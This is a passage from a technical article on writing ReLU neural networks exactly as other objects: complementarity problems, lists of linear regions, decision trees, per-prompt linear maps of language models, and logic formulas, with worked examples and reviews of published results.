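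A single neuron that takes its own output as input can have more than one solution or none. Suppose λ = ReLU(2·λ + c). With c = −1, both λ = 0 and λ = 1 are solutions. With c = 1 there is no solution, because λ = 0 would give an output of 1, and a positive λ would have to satisfy λ = 2·λ + 1, which gives λ = −1. Such a network does not define a function, so it has no input-output behaviour to translate.

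A solution exists and is unique for every constant vector U·x + b exactly when I − W is a P-matrix. *Hierarchical Selective Recruitment in Linear-Threshold Brain Networks, Part I* (2018) proves this using the LCP, for a model of brain activity with the same equation. One non-positive principal minor shows that a matrix is not a P-matrix, but confirming that it is one can require checking all 2^n − 1 principal minors. Even when a solution must exist, finding it can be hard. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves a hardness result about two-player games by rewriting loops of max functions as LCPs.

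Designers therefore use conditions that are easier to check and still guarantee a unique solution:

- Calafiore and El Ghaoui replace every entry of W by its absolute value and require the largest eigenvalue of the result to be below 1. A stricter version requires the absolute weights in each row to add up to less than 1.
- Winston and Kolter require I − W to be strongly monotone, which means that u·(I − W)u ≥ m·|u|² for every vector u and some fixed m > 0. They build W as (1 − m)·I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and A and B can be any square matrices. The B terms cancel in the inequality and the A term only helps, so the guarantee holds throughout training.
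- Detailleur and colleagues use a looser version for a broader class, recurrent equilibrium networks. It allows each neuron its own positive scaling factor in the monotonicity test.

The table applies these conditions to the example network and to a single neuron with λ = ReLU(−3·λ + c).

| Condition | Example network | Neuron with weight −3 |
|---|---|---|
| I − W is a P-matrix | passes | passes |
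| Largest eigenvalue of absolute weights below 1 | passes (0) | fails (3) |
| Absolute weights in each row add up to less than 1 | fails (3) | fails (3) |
| Strongly monotone | fails | passes |
| Strongly monotone after scaling | passes | passes |

Both have a unique solution for every input, although each fails at least one of the simpler tests.

Even when a solution exists, applying the formula repeatedly may not find it. With c = 1, the neuron with weight −3 has the solution λ = 0.25, but starting from λ = 0, the formula alternates between 1 and 0. Winston and Kolter instead move only part of the way at each step, which converges if the steps are small enough. The solver stops at an approximation, so the computed output has an error even when the equation is exact. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (2026) bounds this error for layers that multiply the distance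 between any two points by at most some κ < 1. If applying the layer once more moves the computed point by r, its distance from the true solution is at most r/(1 − κ). With κ = 0.9 and r = 10^(−6), the error is at most 10^(−5).

Even when its complementarity problem has a unique solution, a controller of this kind needs a separate proof of stability. Calafiore and El Ghaoui train the controller, test it with a matrix inequality or a check on a limited region, and retrain it if it fails. Their inequality requires only that each ReLU's output lie between zero and the weighted sum. This is weaker than the full complementarity conditions, so a stable controller can fail the test.

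### Optimising without binary variables

Complementarity conditions can also replace the binary variables when a network is part of a larger optimisation problem. Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021), in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, require the sum of all the products λi·wi to be at most zero. No product can be negative, so each must be zero. The solver can then improve a solution gradually instead of branching, but the products make the problem nonconvex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum, a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

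Minimising y − 0.1·s over the unit square shows this in the example network. A local solver that starts at s = 0.5 lowers the objective by reducing s, and stops at s = 0, where the objective is 0. The true minimum is −0.2, at s = 2, but to reach it the solver would first have to pass through higher values, which peak around s = 1. Branching on z2 would compare both sides of this peak.

Yang and colleagues compared the two forms on 100 images of handwritten digits. The task was to find the smallest change that would make a network classify each image as a zero, with a limit of one hour per image.

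| Hidden neurons | Mean time, binary | Proved optimal, binary | Mean change, binary | Mean time, complementarity | Mean change, complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 s | 100 | 1.79 | 0.3 s | 1.80 |
| 100 | 3,078 s | 16 | 2.16 | 22.9 s | 2.18 |
| 100 + 100 | 3,600 s | 0 | 54.83 | 57.0 s | 1.78 |

The local solutions were slightly worse than the binary ones on the smaller networks, but far better on the largest because the binary solver ran out of time. In an engine-design problem, some local solutions were up to 10% worse than the best known solution.

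They also revisited Grimstad and Andersson's oil field, with the choice of pipes fixed at random. With deep networks, the complementarity form produced a plan within 2 seconds in all ten trials, while the binary form produced none within an hour. Better bounds might have changed that result, as they did for Grimstad and Andersson.

A local solver can find an adversarial example, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Verification therefore still needs branching or another method that covers every case.

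*DCEmbed* (2026) also avoids binary variables for the neurons, but does so by writing the network as the difference of two convex functions. It represents these functions exactly, using one continuous variable and two linear inequalities per hidden neuron. It then solves a series of easier problems that approximate the network but keep the rest of the model exact, including any yes-or-no decisions already in the model.

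## How many linear pieces does a network have?

The mixed-integer program and the complementarity problem rely on a solver to find the right activation pattern. One can instead list every pattern that occurs, together with the inputs that produce it and the formula the network computes on those inputs. The list is exact for all real inputs and each entry is easy to read, so its usefulness depends mostly on its length.

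### From a pattern to a formula

For each layer, write the activation pattern as a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Multiplying by D keeps the weighted sums of the "on" neurons and replaces the rest with zero, just as the ReLUs do on any input with that pattern. For two layers of ReLUs with weight matrices W1 and W2 and bias vectors b1 and b2, the output is therefore

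D2·(W2·D1·(W1·x + b1) + b2) = (D2·W2·D1·W1)·x + D2·(W2·D1·b1 + b2).

With D1 and D2 fixed, this is one matrix times the input, plus a constant. Deeper networks work the same way, with one D per layer.

In the example network, both rows of W1 are (1, 1), b1 = (0, −1), W2 = (1, −2) and b2 = 0. When all three neurons are on, D1 and D2 change nothing. W2·W1 is (−1, −1) and W2·b1 is 2, so the output is 2 − x1 − x2. When only z2 is off, D1 has the diagonal (1, 0), W2·D1 is (1, 0), and the output is x1 + x2.

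The inputs that produce a given pattern satisfy one inequality per neuron. The neuron's weighted sum is positive if the neuron is on, and zero or negative if it is off. Each sum is linear once the states of the earlier neurons are fixed, so the inequalities describe a polyhedron, a convex set with flat sides. Three neurons have 2^3 = 8 possible patterns, but only four of them occur. For instance, z2 cannot be on while z1 is off, because s = x1 + x2 would have to be both above 1 and at most 0. Parallel lines divide the plane into the regions for the four patterns that occur.

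| Inputs | Neurons that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| s ≤ 0 | none | 0 |
| 0 < s ≤ 1 | z1, y | s |
| 1 < s < 2 | z1, z2, y | 2 − s |
| s ≥ 2 | z1, z2 | 0 |

The network has four activation regions but only three formulas, because its output is zero on both outer regions.

### Six definitions of a linear region

Whether the example network has three or four linear regions is a matter of definition. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in common use that can give different counts, and traced several small errors in earlier papers to confusion between them. They illustrate the differences with a network that has two inputs, p and q, and no biases:

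u1 = ReLU(p), u2 = ReLU(q), u3 = ReLU(−q)

v1 = ReLU(−u1 + u2 − u3), v2 = ReLU(u2), v3 = ReLU(u3)

output = v1 − v2 + v3

Since u2 − u3 = q, the output simplifies to max(−q, min(0, −p)). Seven activation patterns occur.

| Inputs | Neurons that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 0, q > 0 | u2, v1, v2 | 0 |
| p ≤ 0, q = 0 | none | 0 |
| p ≤ 0, q < 0 | u3, v3 | −q |
| p > 0, q < 0 | u1, u3, v3 | −q |
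| p > 0, q = 0 | u1 | 0 |
| p > 0, 0 < q ≤ p | u1, u2, v2 | −q |
| p > 0, q > p | u1, u2, v1, v2 | −p |

Two of the seven regions are half-lines with no area, which leaves five. Three of the five share the formula −q and together form a wedge wider than a half-plane. The wedge is not convex, so it takes at least two convex pieces to cover it, which makes a minimum of four in total. If the pieces need not be convex, three are enough.

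| Definition | What counts as one region | This network | Example network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | all inputs with the same pattern | 7 | 4 |
| Proper activation region | the same, if it has full dimension | 5 | 4 |
| Convex region | a convex piece with one formula, using as few pieces as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Open connected region | a largest connected open set with one formula | 3 | 4 |
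| Closed connected region | a largest connected closed set with one formula | 3 | 4 |
| Affine region | all inputs that fit one formula, connected or not | 3 | 3 |

In any network, the counts never increase from one row to the next. Open and closed regions differ because two formulas can have the same values on a thin set. On the half-line p > 0, q = 0, the formulas 0 and −q are equal, so the closed region for the formula 0 includes the half-line, even though the network equals −q on both sides of it. In other networks, such a thin set can join two separate areas into one closed region. One function in the paper has 9 open connected regions, 8 closed ones and 7 affine ones.

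The first two definitions depend on the network's neurons, while the other four depend only on the function it computes. For instance, adding a neuron ReLU(x1 − x2) with an output weight of zero to the example network cuts each of the four activation regions in two but leaves the function unchanged. For typical weights, the definitions differ less. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that for almost all weights, most activation regions belong to different linear regions.

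### How depth can multiply regions

A network with N neurons has at most 2^N activation patterns. In a single layer, each neuron switches along one flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs. Zaslavsky proved in 1975 that N such boundaries divide a space with d dimensions into at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

regions, where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of N. Boundaries in general position reach this maximum. The first layer of the example network falls short of it, because its two lines are parallel and make three regions instead of four.

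Further layers can produce many more pieces by folding the input space. As s goes from 0 to 2, the example network's output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which folds the interval in half. If we double this output and feed it to a second copy of the network in place of s, the second copy's output rises and falls once as s goes from 0 to 1 and again as s goes from 1 to 2, giving four sloped pieces. A third copy, fed the same way, gives eight. Ten copies contain 30 neurons and produce 1,024 sloped pieces, whereas a single layer of 30 neurons with input s can produce at most 31 pieces.

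Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, extended this idea to any number of inputs. They divide the n neurons of a layer into d groups, and each group folds one input into ⌊n/d⌋ segments, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Whatever boundaries the last layer draws then appear in every fold. With L layers of n neurons each, the maximum number of regions is therefore at least

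⌊n/d⌋^(d·(L−1)) · (C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)).

For three layers of 20 neurons and two inputs, this construction gives 100 · 100 · 211, or 2.11 million, regions. A single layer of 60 neurons has at most 1,831. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) improved the construction slightly, raising the figure to 3.09 million, and proved an upper bound of 211³, about 9.4 million, for the three-layer network.

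Deep networks lose this advantage when they have at least as many inputs as neurons. A single layer of N neurons can then produce all 2^N patterns, and Serra and colleagues proved that the same number of neurons split into several layers of equal width always produce fewer.

### Why typical networks have far fewer

The folding construction needs carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick asked instead how many regions a network with random weights has on average. They proved that in a large enough cube of the input space, the average number per unit of volume is at most

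(T·N)^d / d!

when there are at least as many neurons as inputs. The constant T depends on how steeply the neurons' sums change with the input and how concentrated the biases are, but the formula does not otherwise contain the depth. They also argue informally that the average over the whole space is at most about N^d/d!, which is roughly the count for a single layer. For 60 neurons and two inputs, that is 1,800, however the neurons are arranged in layers.

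To create many regions, a neuron's weighted sum must cross zero many times as the input moves along a line, switching the neuron on and off. This requires either very steep slopes or slopes and biases that fit together closely. The chain of folds has both, since its slopes double with each copy and every threshold is exactly where the next fold requires it. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a small change to the weights never lowers the number of linear regions, so random weights have some chance of producing a highly folded network, but the chance may be tiny.

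The theorem does not guarantee that T stays small during training. Hanin and Rolnick therefore trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two of the images. The count started near N²/2, dipped slightly and recovered, but never grew exponentially. It also stayed close to its initial value when they trained networks to memorise random data, a task where having many regions should help.

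In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) counted every region of networks with four layers of 16 neurons, trained on artificial data. Networks with four inputs had 624,000 regions on average, while N^d/d! gives 699,000. Networks with five inputs had 5.0 million on average, while the formula gives 8.9 million.

"Few" regions therefore means few when the network has few inputs. For digit images with 784 pixels, a network with 60 neurons may have about 1,800 regions in a plane through the input space. In the full space, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is 2^60, which is uninformative because 60 neurons have only 2^60 possible on/off patterns.

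### Listing the regions

Counting regions is #P-hard even for one hidden layer, but programs can list them all for some networks. Gaines and Bi start from any input, find its activation pattern, and write down the inequalities that define its region. For each neuron, a linear program tests whether loosening that neuron's inequality would enlarge the region. If so, the neuron forms one of the region's faces, and flipping its state gives the pattern on the other side. The search repeats this for each new region until it finds no more. Gaines and Bi proved that a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, regardless of the network's width and depth.

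Their method assumes that each face belongs to a single neuron. This holds for almost all weights but fails for the example network, where z1 and y both switch at s = 0 and so give identical inequalities. Loosening one inequality leaves the other in place, so both appear redundant, and a search that starts at s = 0.5 finds three regions but misses s ≤ 0.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by flipping all neurons that share a face. Its program also works layer by layer. It lists the regions that the first layer makes, then divides each of them separately using the next layer, so many processor cores can work at once. The table gives some of its results, each for a bounded set of inputs. On the Rejoin and TaxiNet networks, two other programs that produce the same kind of list had not finished after an hour.

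| Network | Inputs | Neurons | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | 940 s |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | 78 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 8 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 5 s |

The number of neurons and inputs is a poor guide to the length of the list. Gaines and Bi also used a network with 128 neurons and 8 inputs, theirs for predicting house prices, and stopped their search at 8 million regions, before it was complete. But they were searching the whole input space, while the LunarLander list covers only a box within it.

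A long list is also much larger than the network it translates. The two hidden layers of the Rejoin network contain about 68,000 weights and biases. The network's list has nine numbers per formula, which comes to 57 million numbers per output, not counting the inequalities that define where each formula applies.

Listing the linear pieces can still make a proof easier. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that a system is stable using a Lyapunov function V that is itself a ReLU network. V is linear within each region, so its minimum there lies at a corner, and checking the corners is enough to determine whether V is positive. Proving that V falls over time still requires branch and bound, because the system's equations are nonlinear, but the slope of V is now constant in each subproblem. For a robot arm with two joints, the check took 143 seconds. Two leading verifiers that treated the whole domain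 at once had not finished after an hour, although one of them was faster on an easier system.

When a network has many inputs and few neurons, a mixed-integer program can count its regions. Serra and colleagues encode the network with binary variables that mark whether each neuron is on, and the solver finds every combination of values that has a solution. A neuron whose sum is exactly zero allows both values, so boundary points could count as extra regions. To exclude them, the program maximises the smallest output among the neurons that are on, and counts a combination only if this output can be positive. Serra and colleagues counted the regions of digit classifiers with 784 inputs and 22 hidden neurons.

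Other methods count or list only some of the regions. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) counts exactly how many regions each of 200 random lines crosses, in networks with up to 384 neurons. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) lists only the regions that meet the boundary of a chosen set, which is enough to check a property that matters only there. It finds all of these boundary regions if the boundary is connected.

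### Splines and tropical polynomials

Two branches of mathematics also describe these pieces. In the first, the theory of splines, each neuron outputs the larger of two linear formulas, 0 and its weighted sum. A layer's pattern for a given input is then the set of neurons whose weighted sums add up to the largest total. Each pattern has a centre, the sum of its "on" neurons' weight vectors, and an input belongs to the pattern for which the squared distance to the centre, minus a constant for that pattern, is smallest. This division is called a power diagram. It resembles a map of a city divided by nearest post office, except that the constants make some offices' areas larger. Balestriero and colleagues proved in 2019 that every layer divides its inputs in this way, and that later layers subdivide the result.

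Tropical geometry studies polynomials in which "adding" means taking the maximum and "multiplying" means ordinary addition. A tropical polynomial is therefore a maximum of linear formulas. The example network is a difference of two such maxima:

y = max(0, s, 2s − 2) − max(0, 2s − 2).

The first bends at s = 0 and s = 2, and the second bends at s = 1. These three points are the boundaries between the activation regions. Zhang, Naitzat and Lim proved in 2018 that the functions computed by ReLU networks with whole-number weights are exactly the differences of tropical polynomials. According to Stargalla and colleagues, Piwek and colleagues have since used tropical geometry in an algorithm that counts regions exactly.

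### Are regions the natural unit of interpretation?

Researchers who try to explain networks usually look for meaning in single neurons or in directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. But many neurons respond to unrelated things, such as dog noses and metal poles in one image classifier. Directions can also mislead, because multiplying a hidden layer's outputs by a constant keeps their direction but can switch later neurons on or off. When Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) did this for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. Their paper, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed using activation regions instead, which it called polytopes. Within one region, the network applies a single formula. Neighbouring regions usually differ in whether one neuron is on, so their formulas tend to be similar, and the paper suggested that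 a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar formulas.

The example network offers some support for this idea. Its output is 0 and its formula is the same at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the activation patterns differ. No neuron is on at (0, 0), while z1 and z2 are on at (1, 1). The patterns therefore distinguish "neither input" from "both inputs".

Black and colleagues tested three predictions on larger networks.

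- **Groups of similar patterns should each have one meaning.** They clustered activation patterns from the language model GPT-2 small and found groups for related words, such as terms for patients in medical trials. But directions found with a standard method also mostly had one meaning each, so this result does not favour regions over directions.
- **More boundaries should lie between images of different classes than between images of the same class.** They divided the number of neurons whose state differed between two images by the distance between the images' activations. The result was higher for different classes, and the gap widened in later layers. It was small, however, and did not appear in an untrained network.
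- **When a hidden layer's outputs are scaled, the predicted class should change where boundaries are dense.** This held only in part. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original outputs and zero, but scaling the outputs up also changed the class, in places with few boundaries.

The obvious objection is that the regions are too many and too small. Gaines and Bi's network had more than 8 million with only 128 neurons, and no one can read that many formulas. Hanin and Rolnick's earlier paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), found that in untrained networks, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The formula for one input may therefore cover hardly any others. Activation regions can also depend on details that do not affect the output, such as the extra neuron with weight zero.

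Black and colleagues acknowledged that the number of regions grows exponentially, so they worked with groups of regions. But clustering puts each input in only one group, so it cannot describe a picture as containing both fur and a wheel, as a combination of directions can. They wrote that they were "not sure" whether the benefits justify the drawbacks. They said regions would add little if networks mostly represent features as directions that keep their meaning everywhere.

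Later work has found that regions do carry information about the data. Gaines and Bi sampled 10,000 training examples for each of three networks and found that regions containing data tend to have more neighbours than other regions, though they could not fully explain why. They also cite a 2024 study by Balestriero and colleagues that used the geometry of language models to detect toxic text. Both results come from measuring regions rather than interpreting each one. Black and colleagues left open how to define regions in transformers, which are not piecewise linear.

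## Do exact decision trees and linear maps explain a network's answers?

A list of linear pieces is easier to use with a procedure for finding the right piece. A decision tree provides one through a series of yes-or-no tests, whose answers lead to a leaf that holds the output. People like small trees because they can follow every step. An exact tree for a trained network might therefore seem to combine the network's accuracy with a small tree's readability.

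### A tree for the example network

The exact tree has one level for each neuron, in the order the network computes them. Each level tests whether its neuron is on. In the example network, with s = x1 + x2, the test for z1 is s > 0 and the test for z2 is s > 1. The test for y depends on the first two results, because they determine the formula for the sum z1 − 2·z2. Three levels give 2^3 = 8 leaves.

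| z1 on? | z2 on? | Test for y | Output if yes | Output if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 > 0 | unreachable | 0 |
| no | yes | 2 − 2s > 0 | unreachable | unreachable |
| yes | no | s > 0 | s | unreachable |
| yes | yes | 2 − s > 0 | 2 − s | 0 |

Inputs can reach only four of the eight leaves, one for each activation region. Without the unreachable leaves, the tree needs only the tests s > 0, s > 1 and s < 2.

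Larger ReLU networks work the same way, and each test in the exact tree compares a weighted sum of the original inputs with a threshold. For images with 784 pixels, a single test can have 784 weights. In the small trees people can read, each test uses only one input, such as "is the patient over 50?". No finite tree of single-input tests, with a linear formula at each leaf, matches the example network on all real inputs, because such tests cut the plane into rectangles and the network changes formula along diagonal lines. On binary inputs, a readable tree that tests x1 and then x2 does match the network.

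*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) gave one algorithm that turns ReLU classifiers into exact decision trees and another that produces simpler, approximate ones. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) claims that any network, with any activation function, can be turned into an exact tree. For curved activation functions this has little practical use, because the tree would need infinitely many branches.

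Decision trees can also be translated into networks. In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee built networks from the gradients of ReLU networks, using the fact that these gradients are constant within each linear region. They showed that M neurons can represent a tree with 2^M leaves, because the branches share weights. Writing a network out as a tree undoes this sharing.

### From 39 nodes to 7.6 million

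In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues build only the branches of the tree that at least one sample in a data set follows. Their program, RENTT, finds these branches by running the data set through the network and recording the activation patterns that occur. The table shows the sizes of some of the trees.

| Data | Samples | Hidden neurons | Nodes in the tree |
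|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of one number | artificial | 12 | 39 |
| Linear formula in three inputs | artificial | 12 | 48 |
| Wine quality | 178 | 12 | 68 |
| California house prices | 20,640 | 12 | 159 |
| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 12 | 398 |
| Forest cover type | 581,012 | 96 | 7,638,684 |

A full decision tree for 12 neurons would have 4,096 leaves, so the pruning removes most of it. The forest network, which predicts the kind of trees growing on a patch of land from 54 measurements, has about 5,800 weights and biases. Its decision tree has more than a thousand nodes for each weight or bias, and 13 for each sample in the data.

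Even the small trees can be longer than necessary. The second network in the table learned the one-line formula 4a + b + 0.001c almost perfectly, but its tree has 48 nodes because it records what the neurons do, including switches that barely affect the output.

RENTT's pruning also narrows the translation's scope. The tree is exact on the training and test data, but a new input may have an activation pattern that did not occur in that data. Suppose we build the example network's tree from the four corners of the unit square. The corners have s = 0, 1 or 2, so none of them reaches the leaf 2 − s. Pruning removes that leaf, and the tree gives no output for (0.5, 1). Monke and colleagues point out that adding missing branches later requires keeping the original network. Removing only the impossible branches would keep the tree exact for every input, but it would take much more time and memory.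 *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) also aims for a tree equivalent to the network on a set of decisions the network has computed.

RENTT is fast mostly because it covers only observed patterns. Extrapolating from small networks, Monke and colleagues estimate that it would convert a network with 10,000 hidden neurons in 3 to 30 minutes, while the exact algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues would take about 10^57 seconds. But the measurements behind these estimates used data sets with at most 1,728 samples, and a tree built from observed patterns cannot have more leaves than samples. Even with that limit, the estimated memory for 10,000 neurons is 31 to 630 gigabytes.

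### Reading importance from a leaf

Monke and colleagues call these trees too complex to understand. They use the formula at each leaf to measure how much each input matters, in two ways. An input's *effect* is its weight in the formula, which is how much the output changes per unit change in the input. Its *contribution* is that weight multiplied by the input's value. The contributions and the formula's constant add up to the output.

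At (0.5, 1), the example network follows the formula 2 − x1 − x2. Each input has an effect of −1, so the two inputs contribute −0.5 and −1. Adding these to the constant 2 gives the output, 0.5. One can get these numbers from the input's activation pattern, without building a tree. The biology company Arcadia Science has used such exact formulas to interpret ReLU networks that model gene expression and the link between genes and traits.

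The two most popular alternatives treat the network as a black box. LIME runs it on many variations of an input and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP takes the difference between the network's output for an input and its average output over a set of background data, and divides this difference among the input's features. To find a feature's share, it fixes the features one after another at their actual values and averages the change in output from fixing that feature over all possible orders.

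With the four corners as background data, the example network's average output is 0.5. Fixing x1 at 0.5 or, separately, x2 at 1 leaves that average unchanged. The output at (0.5, 1) is also 0.5, so SHAP gives both inputs an importance of zero. The exact formula gives them −0.5 and −1. Both methods add up to the right output once their constant terms are included, but SHAP compares the input with the background data, while the formula compares it with zero.

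More than one comparison is reasonable. At (1.2, 1), the example network outputs 0 and both exact effects are zero, which correctly implies that small changes to the inputs leave the output at 0. But replacing the second input with 0 would raise the output to 0.8, so the exact formula would mislead someone who wants to know which inputs keep the output at zero.

In the RENTT experiments, Monke and colleagues treat the leaf formulas as the "ground truth" and report that LIME, SHAP and a similar method differ from them by more than 150% on real data, and by as much as 10,400% in classification. Part of the gap comes from different starting points. For the network that computes an absolute value, SHAP starts from 0.5 and the formula from 0, and the two agree once this offset is removed. They also acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that the comparison may favour whichever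 meaning one prefers.

Another of their experiments applied LIME and SHAP to both the network and its tree, a comparison that doesn't depend on how importance is defined. The two compute the same function, so any method that uses only outputs should give nearly the same answer for both. On classification tasks, however, the results differed by 14% to 277%. Monke and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP are unreliable, and suggest that very small average importances may have inflated the percentages. Another possible cause is that LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, while the pruned tree is guaranteed to match the network only on the original data.

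The leaf formulas correctly describe the network in that they reproduce its output and its response to small changes, but Monke and colleagues have not yet tested whether the formulas help users.

### A linear map for one prompt

Golden's method, introduced in the first section, gives a similar decomposition for language models, with one matrix per token. It works because each nonlinear part of these models can be written as A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. Freezing a part means treating A(x) as a constant.

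- **Normalisation** divides a token's list of numbers by a measure of its size. For the list (1, 7), the root mean square is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, so the layer outputs (0.2, 1.4). The frozen layer divides by 5 whatever the input. For (2, 14), the real layer still outputs (0.2, 1.4), but the frozen one outputs (0.4, 2.8).
- **Gated activation** multiplies two lists entry by entry. In Llama 3, one list is Swish(W·x) and the other is Z·x, where W and Z are weight matrices. Golden freezes the first list, the gate, which leaves a linear function of x.
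- **Attention** outputs a weighted sum of the tokens' values. Golden freezes the weights that softmax produces. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, the frozen layer computes 0.8 times the first token's value plus 0.2 times the second's. The values are linear in the input, so the result is too.

Multiplying the frozen layers together gives the matrix for each token. The linear layers must have no biases, because multiplying by a matrix cannot add a constant. Many open models meet this condition.

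In a ReLU network, the weights in a region's formula also describe how the output responds to small changes in the input, but the frozen map's weights do not. The Jacobian, the table of each output's slope with respect to each input, describes those responses. For the normalisation layer, multiplying the Jacobian by the input (1, 7) gives (0, 0), because scaling the input slightly leaves the output unchanged. The frozen map gives the layer's actual output, (0.2, 1.4), so no single matrix can both reproduce the output and describe its sensitivity to small changes. When Golden tried to reproduce a language model's output with the ordinary Jacobian, the result was not close.

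Golden first called the models "locally linear" in a version of the paper that included a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compressed to 4 bits per weight. The final version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025), calls the maps "pointwise" linear instead. Its largest model is the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3, and it uses 64-bit arithmetic, which reduces the relative error to below 10^(−13).

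Golden argues that the maps' failure at nearby inputs matters less for language models, because real prompts consist of words from a fixed vocabulary and never fall between them. This is a fair point about tiny changes, but people usually ask why a model gave an answer to learn what would have changed it, and replacing a word moves the input to a different point with a different map.

### Many matrices give the same output

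Reproducing a single output is easy. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix

y·xᵀ/‖x‖²

sends x to y, because xᵀ·x = ‖x‖². It works whatever produced y, even if y is a list of random numbers. If there are k tokens, one can use such a matrix for each token and let each produce y/k. One can also add any matrix that sends x to zero, so there are infinitely many exact answers. For an eight-token prompt in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, Golden's matrices have 75 million entries in total, while reproducing the output imposes only 3,072 equations on them.

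The frozen map must therefore carry something more if it is to explain anything. In the normalisation example, both of these matrices send (1, 7) to (0.2, 1.4):

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Result for (7, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen layer | (0.2, 0) | (0, 0.2) | (1.4, −0.2) |
| y·xᵀ/‖x‖² | (0.004, 0.028) | (0.028, 0.196) | (0, 0) |

The real layer sends (7, −1) to (1.4, −0.2), which matches the frozen layer's output but not the other matrix's. Freezing the root mean square doesn't change the output here because (7, −1) and (1, 7) have the same one. In general, the frozen map is right for any input that leaves the frozen quantities unchanged. It is an exact translation of a modified model whose gates, attention weights and normalisation factors are fixed at their values for one prompt.

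It also shows how the model's actual weights carry each token's information to the output, given those values, but it does not explain the values themselves. If a model answers correctly because its attention weights favored the right name in a long text, the frozen map includes those attention weights as constants but does not show why they favored that name.

Golden tries to interpret the matrices using the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts. Each part takes the amount of one direction in the input, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and adds that much of another direction to the output. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the output directions with the largest singular values in Llama 3.2 correspond to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". The input directions correspond to words from the prompt, such as "bridge"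 and "Marin", along with some unrelated words.

The matrix y·xᵀ/‖x‖² would give similar results. It has only one part, with the token as its input direction and the model's prediction as its output direction. Golden also reports that the matrices are close to having a single part. Their stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, averages 1.01 for the first token in a Qwen 3 model and 1.06 in Llama 3.2. Golden presents this as evidence that the models work in very few dimensions, but y·xᵀ/‖x‖² has a stable rank of exactly 1 for any model.

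The weaker parts are more informative, because the trivial matrix has none. For the phrase "The broken", the second part in Qwen 3 includes the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window, all of which can break. Golden also applies the method to each layer's output. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the early layers give nothing intelligible, but words related to bridges and roads are clear by layer 25. These findings suggest that the matrices contain information about the model's associations, but do not establish that the model uses this information to choose the next word, since for the first token the weaker parts account for only a few percent of the squared strength.

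### Testing the map by changing something

We can test this by changing the input and comparing the model's new output with the map's prediction. Suppose we replace "Marin" with another one-token place name. The frozen map predicts that the output will change by the matrix for "Marin" multiplied by the difference between the two names' lists of numbers. If the real model's output doesn't match, we can rerun it with only the attention weights held fixed, and then with only the gates held fixed, to see which frozen part was responsible.

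The directions found by the decomposition need a similar test. One can remove a direction from a token's list, run the model, and check whether the prediction changes more than it does after removing a random direction of the same size. Every test should use the trivial matrix as a baseline, because any result that it also produces isn't specific to the frozen map.

So far, Golden has published a small pilot experiment in which the maps alter a model's behaviour. The method computes the matrices at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applies them to a new prompt, and mixes the result into the model's calculation for that prompt. With this change, a Qwen 3 model continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". A Llama model's continuation placed the bridge in the Grand Canyon, and a Gemma model's described it as a Broadway show.

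Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture real concepts. But part of the effect may come from adding a fixed list of numbers to a middle layer, which researchers can already do to steer a model towards a topic. Every Llama prompt begins with the same start-of-text token, for which the matrix from the Golden Gate phrase always returns exactly the same list of numbers. Showing that the matrices do more would require comparing them with a fixed list of the same size and with the trivial matrix, on many more than three prompts.

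## When can a network be written as a logic formula or circuit?

If a network's inputs and its neurons' outputs are all 0 or 1, a logic formula can describe the network for every input, whereas a linear map for one prompt holds only for that prompt. McCulloch and Pitts's neurons met this condition. Modern networks can meet it too if their designers replace ReLU with a step function, which outputs 1 when the weighted sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. ReLU networks with real-valued inputs need a logic in which statements can be partly true.

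### One neuron as a decision diagram

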